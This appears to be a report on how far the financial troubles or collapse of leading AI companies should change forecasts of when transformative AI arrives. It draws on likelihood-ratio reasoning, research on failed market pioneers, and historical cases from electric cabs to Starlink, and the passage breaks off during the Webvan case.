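# How much the fate of leading companies tells us about when a technology arrives

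## The question and the terms it needs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the economy and society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Nobody knows when it will arrive, and forecasters usually estimate the probability that it will do so by a particular year, such as 2035 or 2050. They work mainly from trends in what AI models can do and in compute, the computing power that companies use to train, test and run those models. Because a few companies do much of the most advanced work, forecasters also have to decide how business news should affect their estimates.

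At the end of 2026, OpenAI was struggling to close a funding round, according to *Financial Times* reporting relayed in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. Demand fell short, and the company cut its goal to $20 billion. The new valuation was $1.25 trillion, according to The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026). Suppose OpenAI announces that it cannot raise the money at all. Should a forecaster then lower the probability of transformative AI by 2035, or by 2050, and by how much?

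Investors complained specifically about OpenAI's opaque accounts and the speed of its spending, and the company had just posted an operating loss of $13.5 billion for a single quarter. Its chief rival, Anthropic, had meanwhile raised $81 billion in its initial public offering, though its valuation of $1.5 trillion was lower than people had expected. Shares in AI companies were also falling generally, on worries about the industry's spending and about regulation after the Democrats won the US midterm elections. If OpenAI cannot raise money, the cause could be bad management, nervous investors or a change in politics. It could also be that AI does not earn what it costs, which would bear much more directly on the forecast.

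### What can happen to a company

A firm's health covers its revenue, losses, cash, valuation and ability to raise more money. All of these can worsen for years before the firm reaches an end. The ways a firm can end differ in how much of its product is left afterwards.

In the United States, a company that files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy can keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or looks for a buyer. Character.ai, whose customers build chatbots and role-play with them, filed in October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it wanted a court-supervised sale, would keep the service running in the meantime, and would wind the platform down if no workable bid came. The filing could therefore end with the product shut down or running under a new owner. Parts of a bankrupt company can also go to other firms. According to CBS News' *Character.ai files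 for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026), Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to Character.ai's intellectual property.

A company can sell a business without being bankrupt. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993), a historical study of 50 product categories by two marketing scholars, gives an example from colour television. RCA had been selling sets since 1954, and its brand still had the highest market share when the study was written. General Electric, which by then owned RCA, sold the television business to Thomson Electronics of France because its earnings were too low. General Electric chose to retreat from the field when it could have carried on, and buyers could still choose an RCA television.

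A fall in valuation is milder. A valuation is the price investors put on a whole company, so it changes with their guesses about future profit and with what else they could do with the money. If OpenAI closes its round at $1.25 trillion, its valuation will be about a tenth lower than it hoped, but it will have $20 billion more to spend. When valuations fall steeply across a whole industry, people say that a bubble has burst. *Is the AI industry in a bubble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a bubble as a period when asset prices greatly exceed the value that long-term fundamentals justify. By that definition, a bubble can form around a technology that works if investors pay too much for it.

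Golder and Tellis count a firm as failed when sales in the category end under the brand name it entered with. This rule is easy to apply to old records but gives some odd results. RCA counts as a survivor although its owner gave the business up. A firm that made good money for a decade and then dropped its brand counts as a failure, and they concede that some of their failed firms may have earned a good return. A company that has missed a fundraising target has not failed in their sense, so their failure rates do not apply to it directly.

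### Who came first, and what counts as arrival

People often call a company "the pioneer" without saying what it did first. Golder and Tellis separate three roles. An inventor is a firm that develops patents or important technologies in a new product category. The product pioneer is the first firm to develop a working model or sample, and the market pioneer is the first firm to sell in that category.

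Mainframe computers illustrate the difference between inventors, product pioneers and market pioneers. Much of the early research took place during the Second World War, and many firms count as inventors. A team at the University of Pennsylvania developed the product pioneer, the ENIAC. Remington Rand became the market pioneer in 1951, when it sold a Univac to the US Census Bureau. IBM followed in 1953, when the government laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, bought one of its machines, and by 1955 it dominated the market. Anyone who judged the computer's prospects by Remington Rand's fortunes would have been wrong within four years, because the company lost its lead to a rival that was doing so well with the same technology.

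From here on, "pioneer" alone means the market pioneer, as it does in Golder and Tellis. A "leading firm" is one that outsiders treat as being at the front of a technology at a given time, whether or not it was first. The two are often different companies. In the categories that Golder and Tellis studied, the firm with the largest market share during the early growth phase had entered, on average, 13 years after the pioneer. Outsiders' judgement of who leads can also become outdated quickly. In the 1960s the magazine *Financial World* called Howard Johnson's the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains", a description that a modern reader would associate with McDonald's.

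OpenAI is a leading firm in this sense. Whether it is also a pioneer depends on how we define its product category, and Golder and Tellis warn that a category's boundaries may become clear only in retrospect. Nobody sells transformative AI yet, so it has no market pioneer, and findings about pioneers apply to today's AI companies only by analogy.

"Arrival" is as ambiguous as "pioneer". A technology can arrive as a working prototype, at its first sale, when people begin to adopt it rapidly, or at maturity, when it works reliably, sells widely and no longer depends on speculative funding. Decades can separate these stages. Golder and Tellis date Bell Labs' colour television to 1929 and RCA's entry into the market to 1954. For microwave ovens, they name Raytheon as the product pioneer in 1946 and Amana as the market pioneer in 1966. A forecast that correctly dated the microwave oven's prototype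 could therefore have been twenty years too early for its arrival in shops.

The choice of stage matters for AI because transformative AI is defined by its effects on the economy and society. A laboratory could reach the prototype stage by building a sufficiently capable system in private, without changing the economy. A shortage of money also has different effects at different stages. A company that runs out of money before it has a prototype stops doing research. After the first sale, a shortage mostly limits how fast the company can serve more customers, and a competitor with a similar product may serve them instead.

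### Failure as a sign and failure as a cause

A company's collapse could change a forecast in two ways. It could be evidence about how good or how near the technology is, perhaps because investors withdrew when they saw that the models had stopped improving. Or the collapse could itself slow the technology down, because researchers lose their jobs and planned data centres go unbuilt. This report calls the first "failure as a sign" and the second "failure as a cause". In the discussion of an AI bubble that began on the Effective Altruism Forum in autumn 2025, the same two ideas were called finance as an "indicator" and finance as an "input".

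One way to separate a failure's role as a cause from its role as a sign is to suppose that a government covers OpenAI's whole shortfall the day after its funding round collapses. If the failure mattered only as a cause, the rescue undoes the damage and the forecast should return to where it was. If it mattered only as a sign, the forecast should not change after the rescue, because the investors' reasons for staying away are as sound or unsound as before.

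Some events can affect when a technology arrives much more than they inform us about it, and for others the reverse is true. If a fire destroyed a company's largest data centre, the loss might delay its next model by months, but nobody would learn anything about whether the model would have worked. If a company quietly closed a small research group because its experiments had stopped giving results, the closure might involve little money, but an outsider who learned the reason for it would have good grounds to reconsider the method.

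Character.ai's bankruptcy is weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, and it has little effect on that date. The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", and CBS News reported that families had sued it, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform. Ruwitch (2026), in *An AI chatbot files for bankruptcy* for National Public Radio, also mentioned the loss of top talent. The lawsuits concern the safety of companion chatbots and who is liable for them, and could follow from a product that holds teenagers' attention very well. The bankruptcy removes one chatbot service from the market, or only changes its owner.

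The two routes also call for different evidence. To judge a failure as a cause of delay, a forecaster needs to know how much money, staff and equipment the company supplied, and how quickly others would take them over. Judging it as a sign requires knowing how often such failures happen when the technology is close and when it is far away. Historical records tend to mix the two. If technologies whose leading firms collapsed matured later, the delay may reflect a harder technology, the lost money or both. A forecaster who estimates the delay from that record and then adds more for lost funding will count any effect of that funding loss twice.

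### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is a standard measure of an event's strength as a sign. It is the probability of the event if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 means the event should not change anyone's opinion of the hypothesis. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more the event should change that opinion.

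Suppose a dog barks on nine nights in ten when there is a burglar in the garden, and on eight nights in ten when there is not, because it also barks at cats, foxes and the wind. The likelihood ratio of a bark is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or about 1.1. A neighbour's dog also barks on nine nights in ten when there is a burglar, but on only one night in a hundred otherwise, so its bark has a likelihood ratio of 90. The two dogs are equally good at noticing burglars, but a bark from the neighbour's dog is much stronger evidence that there is one.

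The ratio combines with what one believed beforehand by a simple rule, which is easiest to state in odds:

odds after the event = odds before the event × likelihood ratio

If a burglar comes on one night in a thousand, the odds beforehand are 1 to 999. After the first dog barks they are about 1.1 to 999, and the probability of a burglar is still roughly one in a thousand. After the neighbour's dog barks they are 90 to 999, a probability of about 8 per cent. An event that is common whether or not the hypothesis is true has a ratio close to 1, so it carries little information, however alarming it sounds.

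The absence of a signal is also evidence. On a night when the neighbour's dog stays quiet, the chance of a burglar falls from one in a thousand to about one in ten thousand. Similarly, a forecaster who would push back the date of transformative AI if OpenAI's funding round collapsed must bring it forward, at least slightly, if the round closes. Someone who treats every failure as proof that AI is overrated and every success as hype is not using company news as evidence.

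For AI, the hypothesis might be that transformative AI will not arrive by 2035. The ratio depends a great deal on how we describe the event. Some prominent AI company will very likely miss a fundraising target in the next few years whether transformative AI is near or far, so a missed target, like the first dog's bark, is weak evidence. The leading AI companies are much less likely to all lose their funding in the same year if the technology is close to paying for itself. The reason for a failure also changes the ratio, because a forecaster who knows the reason can replace "the company went bankrupt" with a narrower description, such as "the company went bankrupt after a run of lawsuits".

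Historical studies give only part of what we need to calculate the ratio. Golder and Tellis found that almost half of pioneers fail, but they studied only well-established product categories, so their figure is the failure rate when the product succeeds. That figure alone is not a reason to ignore failures, because the ratio also requires the failure rate among firms whose product never caught on. This second rate is harder to find, since few people write histories of such products.

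### Four views

Writers on AI and on the history of technology give four main answers to the forecaster's question. Some hold that a pioneer's failure says little about its technology, because pioneers often fail in fields that go on to flourish. Others hold that a collapse of the leading AI companies would show that transformative AI is further off than their investors believed. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, leans toward this second view and expresses the hope that people who expect human-level AI soon will go back to fundamentals and rethink. A third view is that losing funding would delay the technology, whatever the loss reveals about it, because frontier research is so expensive. Finally, some forecasters use company revenue as a running measure of progress, because they think customers pay for AI roughly in proportion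 to the useful work it does.

Some of these views are compatible. A forecaster can believe that we would learn almost nothing from OpenAI's bankruptcy about how hard transformative AI is to build, and also that the loss of its spending would delay the technology by a year. It is harder to believe both that revenue measures progress and that a collapse would be uninformative, since a general collapse would probably show up in revenue. The sharpest disagreement is between people who think we would learn little from failure and people who think a collapse would show that the technology is further off. They disagree partly because they have events of different sizes in mind. The first group usually points to single firms, such as Remington Rand, and the second to a whole industry losing its funding at once.

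## The view that a pioneer's failure says little about its technology

People who hold this view usually separate a technology from the money investors have bet on it. The journalist Kelsey Piper did so in a newsletter for the news site Vox in August 2024, when commentators were beginning to call AI a bust. She wrote that an investor has good reason to care whether OpenAI raises money at a lower valuation, but that policymakers and concerned citizens should not confuse whether "current investors' bets will pay off" with "where we're headed as a society". Even if OpenAI's next model could not reason as well as a person, a system that could would still be valuable, and thousands of people would still be trying to build one by different routes. Commercial success can also come long after invention, as it did with electricity, which took decades to spread.

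This argument is about whether the technology will come, and Piper did think a bust would affect when. If the next models disappointed, she expected that "AI will still transform our world — just more slowly". Investors would lose money and many start-ups would close, but engineers would keep improving the models, and people worried about the dangers of AI would gain some time. In her scenario, the bust happens because very expensive new models fail to solve the problems that would justify their cost. That failure causes both the companies' troubles and the slower progress, so a forecaster who saw the troubles would be right to push the date back. No such bust had come by late 2026, when even a disappointing funding round valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion.

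Remmelt (2024) took a similar position in *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, giving a probability of at least 80 per cent that investment in AI and the share prices of AI companies would fall steeply within five years and stay down for at least three months. In the same comment, Remmelt allowed that technology companies could have automated major sectors of physical work within twenty years. By March 2025 Remmelt had revised the crash estimate six times, to 90, 80, 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent, mostly because of news about money and politics. For instance, Remmelt lowered it because of technology leaders' influence on the Trump administration and raised it again after Microsoft cancelled data-centre deals. Remmelt did not mention the twenty-year expectation in any of these updates.

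It is consistent to expect both a crash and automation within twenty years, because that is enough time for the field to crash and recover. A crash in 2028 that delayed the field by five years might hardly lower the probability of transformative AI by 2050, but it could lower the probability by 2035 a good deal, because the field would have less time to recover.

A commenter in *How are you preparing for the possibility of an AI bust*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, went further than Piper or Remmelt. The commenter expected most AI start-ups to fail but thought this would be unrelated to the truth about AI discoveries, because the discoveries would come from a few leading laboratories that market corrections would not reach. The argument depends on those laboratories being protected from market corrections, and OpenAI's trouble raising $30 billion suggests that they no longer are. The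 person who had asked the question also pointed out that it concerned a different case, in which investment drops and transformative AI takes longer than most people expect but still arrives.

### Firms that are right too early

The essayist Gwern argues that firms often fail in fields that later flourish because they misjudge the timing. *Timing Technology* begins with a 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab, whose members described a future of networked, pocket-sized computers. Gwern found their predictions remarkably accurate, but few of the people in the book became rich from them because their timing was off by a few years.

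Gwern argues that a technology is often an obvious goal long before anyone can build it, and that its arrival date depends on bottlenecks no single firm can remove. People foresaw virtual reality in the 1950s, more than half a century before computers and screens were good enough. One bottleneck was the price of small, sharp displays, which fell because manufacturers were making billions of smartphones. The rewards for the firm that gets the timing right are so large that founders keep trying, in case the bottleneck has just gone. On this view, somebody is probably failing at a good idea at any time before it becomes feasible.

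Even firms that arrive at the right moment can come close to failing. Google tried to sell itself to several rivals in its early years, and both SpaceX and Tesla came within days of bankruptcy. Gwern counts 272 American car companies in 1909, of which three came out on top, and two of those three later went bankrupt. One carmaker's failure was almost no evidence about the car itself, because nearly all carmakers were going to disappear anyway. Only a few companies work at the front of AI, so the failure of one is harder to dismiss.

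If firms fail because they are too early, as Gwern argues, then a failure is some evidence that it is too early for the technology. Someone who watched the virtual-reality companies of the 1990s collapse and concluded that the technology was at least a decade away would have been right. How much to conclude from a failure depends on how often firms also fail when the technology is ready. The near-bankruptcies suggest that this is common, but Gwern collects examples without counting cases.

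The essay's recommendation also gives failures some weight. It compares society's choice of projects to a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Under a rule called Thompson sampling, the gambler picks each machine with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best one. Every loss lowers that estimate, but never to zero, so the gambler tries the machine less often without giving it up. Gwern writes that for a good idea "no amount of failures is enough" to prove that nobody should try it again, and that many failures only justify waiting longer between attempts. A forecaster following the same rule would move the predicted arrival date back a little after each failure.

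### Counting the failed pioneers

Writers on this subject usually take their figures from Golder and Tellis, who set out to correct a large body of research that favoured pioneers. Much of that research used the PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategy) database, in which pioneers had an average market share of about 29 per cent and almost half led their markets.

Golder and Tellis saw three faults in this evidence. The databases covered only surviving businesses, so failed pioneers could not lower the average. The databases also relied on one person in each firm to say when it had entered the market, and 52 per cent of the firms in PIMS described themselves as pioneers. A successful firm can sincerely believe it was first if the real pioneer has failed and been forgotten. Finally, PIMS asked whether a firm was "one of the pioneers", which allowed successful early followers to count as pioneers.

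Golder and Tellis studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, using old publications rather than asking firms. They drew usable information from 450 articles in 25 periodicals and from 125 books, preferring accounts that neutral observers had written around the time of the events. They could not identify the first seller in 14 old categories, such as flour, soap and tea, so the main results come from the other 36.

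In those 36 categories, 17 pioneers (47 per cent) had failed. The table compares pioneers with early leaders, the firms with the largest market share when each category began to grow quickly.

| Golder and Tellis, 36 categories | Market pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still or again the market leader | 11% | 53% |

Including failed pioneers explains much of the gap between these results and the older ones. Surviving pioneers alone had an average market share of 19 per cent, about halfway between the 10 per cent for all pioneers and the roughly 30 per cent in earlier research. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest of the difference mainly to correctly identifying which firms came first.

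Pioneers of durable goods, such as dishwashers and video recorders, failed more often (12 of 18) than pioneers of goods that people use up and buy again (5 of 18). Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technological change in durables, which would make the higher rate the closer guide to AI. With so few cases, these rates are imprecise. The 36 categories were not a random sample, but even if they had been, the true overall failure rate could lie anywhere between about 32 and 63 per cent.

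The gap between the pioneer and the early leader averaged 13 years overall, but it was 19 years in categories that began before the Second World War and five years in those that began after it. *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, a review by Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), cites later research on 46 major innovations in which the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations of 1967 to 1986. When rivals follow that quickly, a pioneer's failure is less likely to leave its field without other companies.

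Golder and Tellis think that the early leaders succeeded because they saw a mass market and committed large resources to it, and that in many categories their effort may have started the rapid growth. If so, a category can stay small for years until some firm spends enough to develop it. A pioneer's failure would then be weak evidence about the product's eventual prospects, and when it took off would depend heavily on whether a well-funded firm came next.

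### Disputes about the count

Any count of how often pioneers fail depends on where one product category ends and another begins. Golder and Tellis treat copying machines as one category, with 3M's Thermofax as the pioneer in 1950 and Xerox as a later entrant in 1959. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered plain-paper copying, which they consider a separate market. Golder and Tellis had expected this kind of objection. They argue that if researchers may define categories narrowly enough, every market leader becomes the pioneer of something, and nobody could show that pioneers do badly. Reclassifying Xerox as a pioneer would raise the proportion of pioneers that lead their markets only from 4 in 36 to 5 in 36, and would lower the failure rate by at most three percentage points.

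A more serious difficulty is that other researchers, using other data, do not find pioneers especially likely to fail. Lieberman and Montgomery call the evidence on survival "very mixed". A 1995 survey of earlier work found no relation between order of entry and long-term survival, while some research on foreign investors in China and on markets with strong network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it, found that early entrants did better. Lieberman and Montgomery add that survival is not always the aim, since many start-up founders hope to sell to a larger firm.

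*Order of market entry and survival risk*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, separates products that improved on familiar ones from really new products. Among industrial goods that improved on familiar ones, 184 pioneers had significantly higher survival rates than 298 early followers. Among really new products, 55 pioneers had no such advantage over 101 early followers. Transformative AI would surely belong in the second group.

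Tellis and Golder later extended their work to 66 markets. In an article for MarketingProfs drawn from the resulting book, they report that pioneers "mostly fail" and rarely lead for long. Because the same team used the same approach, this does not settle the disagreement with researchers who used other data.

Much of this dispute matters little to a forecaster. Marketing researchers compare pioneers with followers because they want to know whether being first is an advantage. To calculate the likelihood ratio, a forecaster needs to know how often firms fail even though their technology succeeds. If pioneers and followers both failed half the time when their technology succeeded, being first would be no disadvantage, but the failure of either would still be weak evidence against the technology.

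### The products that never caught on

Golder and Tellis removed one kind of survivorship bias by including dead firms, but another remains because they studied only well-established categories. They expected pioneering to be riskier still in unsuccessful ones. Their 17 main consumer categories include microwave ovens and personal computers. They took another 12 from a magazine's list of brands that had led their markets for decades, and chose the final seven because each had a famous pioneer. Choosing stable brands and famous pioneers works against their conclusion about pioneers, which makes that conclusion more convincing. But the sample still leaves out products that nobody wanted or nobody could make work.

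An invented example shows why products that never catch on matter. Suppose firms launch 200 new kinds of product, and half eventually catch on. Of the 100 pioneers whose products catch on, 47 fail, as in Golder and Tellis's data. The other 100 all fail sooner or later, since a firm cannot go on selling something for which there is no market. A historian who studies only the successful products sees 47 failures in 100 and concludes, correctly, that pioneers often fail in fields that flourish. But someone who hears of a failure without knowing how the product will turn out could be hearing about any of 147 failed firms, 100 of which had a product that never caught on. The news raises the chance that the product will never catch on from 50 to 68 per cent.

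A high failure rate among pioneers of successful products limits how strongly a pioneer's failure can count as evidence that its product will never catch on. If 47 per cent of those pioneers fail, the likelihood ratio is at most 1 divided by 0.47, or about 2.1, because the failure rate among pioneers of products that never catch on cannot exceed 100 per cent. Someone who began with a one-in-five chance that the product would never catch on could raise it to at most about 35 per cent after seeing the pioneer fail. This limit gives some support to the view that such failures are weak evidence, and it holds without any data on the products that disappeared.

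The limit depends on the 47 per cent failure rate, which is probably too high for this purpose. Golder and Tellis count a brand as a failure even if it disappears decades after its category was established, when the technology has already arrived. A forecaster needs the share of pioneers that fail before the technology arrives, which must be smaller. If half of the 17 failures came after the category had taken off, the relevant rate would be about 24 per cent and the limit would rise from 2.1 to about 4.

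It matters even more whether today's AI companies resemble pioneers or early leaders. Only 3 of Golder and Tellis's 36 early leaders failed. By the same arithmetic, the failure of an early leader could have a likelihood ratio as high as 12, enough to raise a 20 per cent doubt about the technology to 75 per cent. Three failures are too few to estimate that ratio precisely, and Golder and Tellis chose their early leaders from categories that were already growing quickly. OpenAI looks like an early leader in chatbots, which already sell widely. In transformative AI, which nobody yet sells, it may not even be a pioneer yet. People who defend the first view by quoting the pioneers' 47 per cent failure rate assume that pioneers are the right comparison.

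Researchers in other fields have met the same selection problem. *Selective Sampling of Empirical Settings in Organizational Studies* (2008) uses simulations to show that scholars who examine only widely adopted practices will underestimate how far organisations copy one another. Denrell and Kovács, in *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, reached a similar conclusion about studies of things that were once popular, and used the text archive of *The New York Times* to include less popular ones. A historian of technology could similarly list every new kind of product that the trade press announced in, say, 1960, and follow them all, so that the list would not depend on which products succeeded.

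Gwern's essay explains survivorship bias among firms well, but its examples of good ideas are mostly ones that eventually worked, such as smartphones, online shops and video calls. People remember Pets.com as too early because other firms now sell enormous quantities of pet food online. If those firms had never succeeded, people would regard Pets.com as another bad idea, and fewer would mention it. Books and the business press add to this bias by focusing on successful organisations. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* attributes many false beliefs about what makes firms succeed to this focus.

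Selection can also mislead us about whole groups of firms. *Abandoning Innovation in Emerging Industries* proposes that a young industry can lose many of its firms in a "mini shakeout" and then grow to a new peak before the main wave of failures. An AI optimist could cite this pattern if several AI companies closed at once, but observers could not tell a mini shakeout from the end of the industry until the industry recovered.

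All of this concerns products that never catch on, whereas forecasters of transformative AI mostly disagree about dates. The useful comparison for them is between successful technologies whose pioneers failed and those whose pioneers did not. If both groups took equally long to mature, a pioneer's failure would be little evidence about when its technology will arrive. Golder and Tellis break down their 13-year gap by period but not by whether the pioneer failed, so it can't be used to make this comparison. Estimating how long a technology takes to recover from its pioneer's failure requires looking at the histories of particular technologies.

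## How long technologies took to mature after pioneers failed

In each of the six cases below, a prominent firm or group of firms failed, and the technology later matured or came close. The cases were chosen because the technology recovered, so they show how long recovery took but not how often it happens. Most of the firms were leading firms rather than pioneers in Golder and Tellis's sense, which makes them a little more like today's AI companies.

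Each lag runs from the firm's collapse to the year the technology passed some test of wide use, such as reaching a certain market share or number of customers. A different test can change the lag by several years, so some cases have two defensible answers.

### The Electric Vehicle Company and electric cars

The Electric Vehicle Company grew out of a small business that began running battery-powered cabs in New York in early 1897. Its new owner, the president of a battery manufacturer, expanded the fleet from thirteen cabs to about a hundred. The historian Rae writes in *The Electric Vehicle Company* that this success probably owed more to the cabs' novelty than to their efficiency. The success still attracted a group of streetcar investors, who bought the company and planned to run electric cabs in all the main American cities.

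The cabs ran on heavy lead batteries. National Geographic's *The forgotten history of New York's first electric taxi fleet* describes a station in a former ice-skating rink on Broadway where staff swapped the batteries. An engineer who studied what was probably the company's service in Chicago in 1899 found that cabs averaged only seven miles on a charge, because staff changed the battery whenever a cab came back (Kirsch and Mom, 2002, *Visions of Transportation*). Kirsch and Mom argue that the batteries' rapid wear was a greater problem. Until a more durable type appeared in 1902, battery life limited the company's chances of long-term profit. The early tyres lasted two or three hundred miles.

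By 1900 the company needed bank loans. It had also bought a patent on petrol-driven vehicles, to earn money whichever kind of car succeeded, and from 1903 most American carmakers paid it royalties. The company received about $682,000 in royalties by the end of 1907 and spent it on keeping its cabs running. In the financial panic of 1907 it went into receivership, the equivalent of bankruptcy, with $12,000 in cash. The rest of the car industry came through the panic well.

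Historians disagree about what the failure showed. Rae thought the company had backed the wrong technology and should have known better, since Thomas Edison had predicted two years before the big expansion that cars would probably run on petrol unless someone invented a better battery. Kirsch and Mom reply that the future of the car was uncertain at the time. They think the company failed partly because it sold rides, while the public came to prefer owning cars. They also count about 850 cabs, while Rae counts about 2,000.

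If the business model was at fault, the collapse was weaker evidence against electric cars than Rae believed. There is some support for this view. Many city delivery fleets used electric trucks into the 1920s. Detroit Electric began making cars in 1907, the year of the collapse, and had built 13,000 of them by 1939, according to the IEEE History Center (2025). But Ford had built 15 million Model Ts by 1927, and electric cars had lost the mass market to petrol, whatever the reason for the cab company's failure.

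Electric cars needed a better battery, as Edison had said. Companies began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991, and the price of a car-sized pack fell by almost 90 per cent between 2010 and 2020. In 2024, 117 years after the cab company's collapse, electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, passed a fifth of new car sales worldwide. A better-run cab company would hardly have made this happen sooner, because the battery chemistry it needed did not exist.

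### Iridium, Teledesic and Starlink

Motorola engineers came up with the Iridium satellite phone system in the late 1980s, when mobile phones worked only in a few dense cities. *The Rise and Fall of Iridium* (MacCormack and Herman 2000), a Harvard Business School teaching case, explains why its satellites flew so low. Communications satellites usually sat about 22,300 miles up, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation and three to five can cover the globe. A mobile phone's signal is too weak to reach that far, so the engineers chose an orbit about 450 miles up. Each satellite covers much less of the Earth from that height, so the system needed 66 of them, which passed calls to one another as they crossed the sky.

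Iridium's satellites were an engineering success. Building a satellite had traditionally taken 18 to 36 months, but Motorola's assembly line finished one every four and a half days. The full network was in orbit by September 1998, and service began on 1 November. But the phone cost $3,000 and did not work inside buildings, and calls cost $3 a minute or more. Iridium's finance chief had predicted 600,000 subscribers by the end of 1999. In March 1999 the company had just over 10,000, and its bankers required 27,000 within the next quarter.

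Iridium filed for bankruptcy in August 1999, nine months after launching its service. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study* gives the root cause as a lack of demand. Cellular networks had spread to the places where people make most of their calls, so only remote areas still needed a satellite phone. Iridium's chief executive admitted in 1997 that the company had underestimated the growth of cellular. It redesigned its phone to use cellular networks where they existed, but it was already putting satellites into orbit. New owners bought the network for $25 million, under 1 per cent of what it had cost, and kept it running for customers such as governments.

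Teledesic had a more ambitious plan, to sell fast internet access from orbit. Craig McCaw, who had made a fortune in mobile phones, and Bill Gates each invested $5 million in 1994. The Seattle Times' *The birth and demise of an idea* (2002) recounts how the plan shrank from 840 satellites at a cost of $9 billion to 300, and then to 30 at a cost of $1 billion. Teledesic raised about $900 million in cash, changed contractors twice and moved its start date from 2001 to 2004. In October 2002 it suspended the contract for its first two satellites and laid off all but ten employees.

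Teledesic (2002) said in its press release that it was still solvent and still believed in the service, but did not think it prudent to keep spending heavily "purely on speculation". It blamed the collapse of the telecommunications industry. A satellite analyst told The Seattle Times that the failures of Iridium and its rival Globalstar would have made Teledesic hard to finance anyway. Iridium's failure therefore seems to have harmed a company that was selling something different.

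The Seattle Times also explained that losing funding hurts a satellite network badly because the company has to build and launch the whole network before it signs up its first customer. It cannot start small while it waits for investors to return, unlike a mobile phone company, which can build one city at a time and use revenue from each to pay for the next.

Launch costs were a deeper obstacle. The University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040* estimates that putting a kilogram into low orbit cost about $20,000 in the early 1970s and stayed near that level until the early 1990s, when McCaw and Gates were making their plans. By 2025 the average was $3,868. A NASA paper, *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost*, gives a much larger fall, from $54,500 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle to $2,720 on SpaceX's Falcon 9. But the Shuttle was unusually expensive,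 and Iridium had used cheaper American and Russian rockets, so the five-fold fall is a better guide to what Teledesic's successors gained.

SpaceX made its own launches cheap by landing and reusing its rocket boosters. It first landed one in 2015 and first reused one in 2017. It launched the first satellites for Starlink, its internet service, in May 2019, according to eoPortal's *Starlink Satellite Constellation*. Starlink began serving customers in 2020, according to text from the company's share prospectus that ChainCatcher reposted. It had 2.3 million customers at the end of 2023 and 4.4 million a year later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX, Ready to Go Public in Massive IPO*. By the third quarter of 2026 it had 13.6 million customers and 11,100 satellites, thirteen times as many satellites as Teledesic had first planned.

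That quarter SpaceX's connectivity business had revenue of $5.25 billion and adjusted earnings of $3.5 billion, according to Telecompaper's *SpaceX Q3 revenues nearly triple on AI business expansion, Starlink growth*. The earnings figure excludes depreciation, which matters for low-orbit satellites because they need regular replacement. Iridium's designers expected to replace theirs every five years. Even so, the business is large, and it serves rural homes much like the ones Teledesic hoped to reach.

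If Starlink's 2.3 million customers in 2023 are the test of maturity, Teledesic was about 21 years too early. Iridium needs a separate test because it sold phone calls. The nearest modern equivalent is Starlink's service for connecting phones directly to satellites, which Broadband Breakfast reports was reaching 7.4 million devices a month in 2026. That was 27 years after Iridium's bankruptcy. The service fills gaps in cellular coverage, which is roughly the role Iridium adopted too late.

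### Lernout & Hauspie and speech recognition

Lernout & Hauspie, a Belgian company founded in 1987, made software that turned speech into text and text into speech. In June 2000 it bought an American rival, Dragon Systems. Three years earlier, according to BioWorld, Dragon had introduced the first general-purpose program for dictating in continuous speech. Users of earlier programs had to pause between words.

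Lernout & Hauspie's accounts were false. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* filed by the SEC, the American financial regulator, in October 2002 describes the deception. In September 1996 a new Belgian company called Dictation Consortium agreed to pay Lernout & Hauspie for a licence and then for developing dictation software. Lernout & Hauspie recorded the money as revenue, and Dictation became its largest reported customer in both 1996 and 1997. In 1998 Lernout & Hauspie bought Dictation for $43.3 million, before it had developed anything for Dictation that could be sold. The SEC called Dictation's payments disguised loans. It also alleged that Lernout & Hauspie had overstated sales in Korea by at least $114 million in ten months.

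The share price fell from $72.50 in March 2000 to 76 cents at the end of December, and the company filed for bankruptcy on 29 November. The fraud is some evidence that the technology was not ready, even though a company can falsify its accounts whatever it sells. The SEC also alleged that by late 1998 the company had too few commercial applications to keep its revenue growing, and that it invented new customers for this reason. Speech recognition was not selling fast enough to justify what investors expected. An honest company with the same products would probably have shrunk instead of collapsing, and that would also have been a sign that the technology was not ready.

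The programs survived. eWeek's *Carrying on Speech Vision* (2001) reports that ScanSoft, a maker of imaging software, bought the Dragon program and a text-to-speech product for $39.5 million. ScanSoft later took the name Nuance, and in 2021 Microsoft agreed to buy it for almost $20 billion.

From about 2010, researchers replaced many of the older statistical methods with many-layered neural networks, trained on far more recorded speech using faster chips. In October 2016, 16 years after the bankruptcy, a Microsoft team reported that its system transcribed recorded phone conversations about as accurately as professional transcribers. If maturity means wide use rather than accuracy, the lag might be 11 years, ending in 2011 when Apple put its voice assistant Siri on the iPhone.

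### Webvan and online groceries

Webvan began delivering groceries around San Francisco in 1999 from a huge automated warehouse, and ordered more like it before it knew whether the first could pay for itself. It expanded into other cities, never got enough orders to keep the warehouses busy, and closed in July 2001. *9 startup ideas that were ahead of their time* (Griffith, 2015) puts investors' losses at over a billion dollars and attributes the failure to Webvan not making money on its service.

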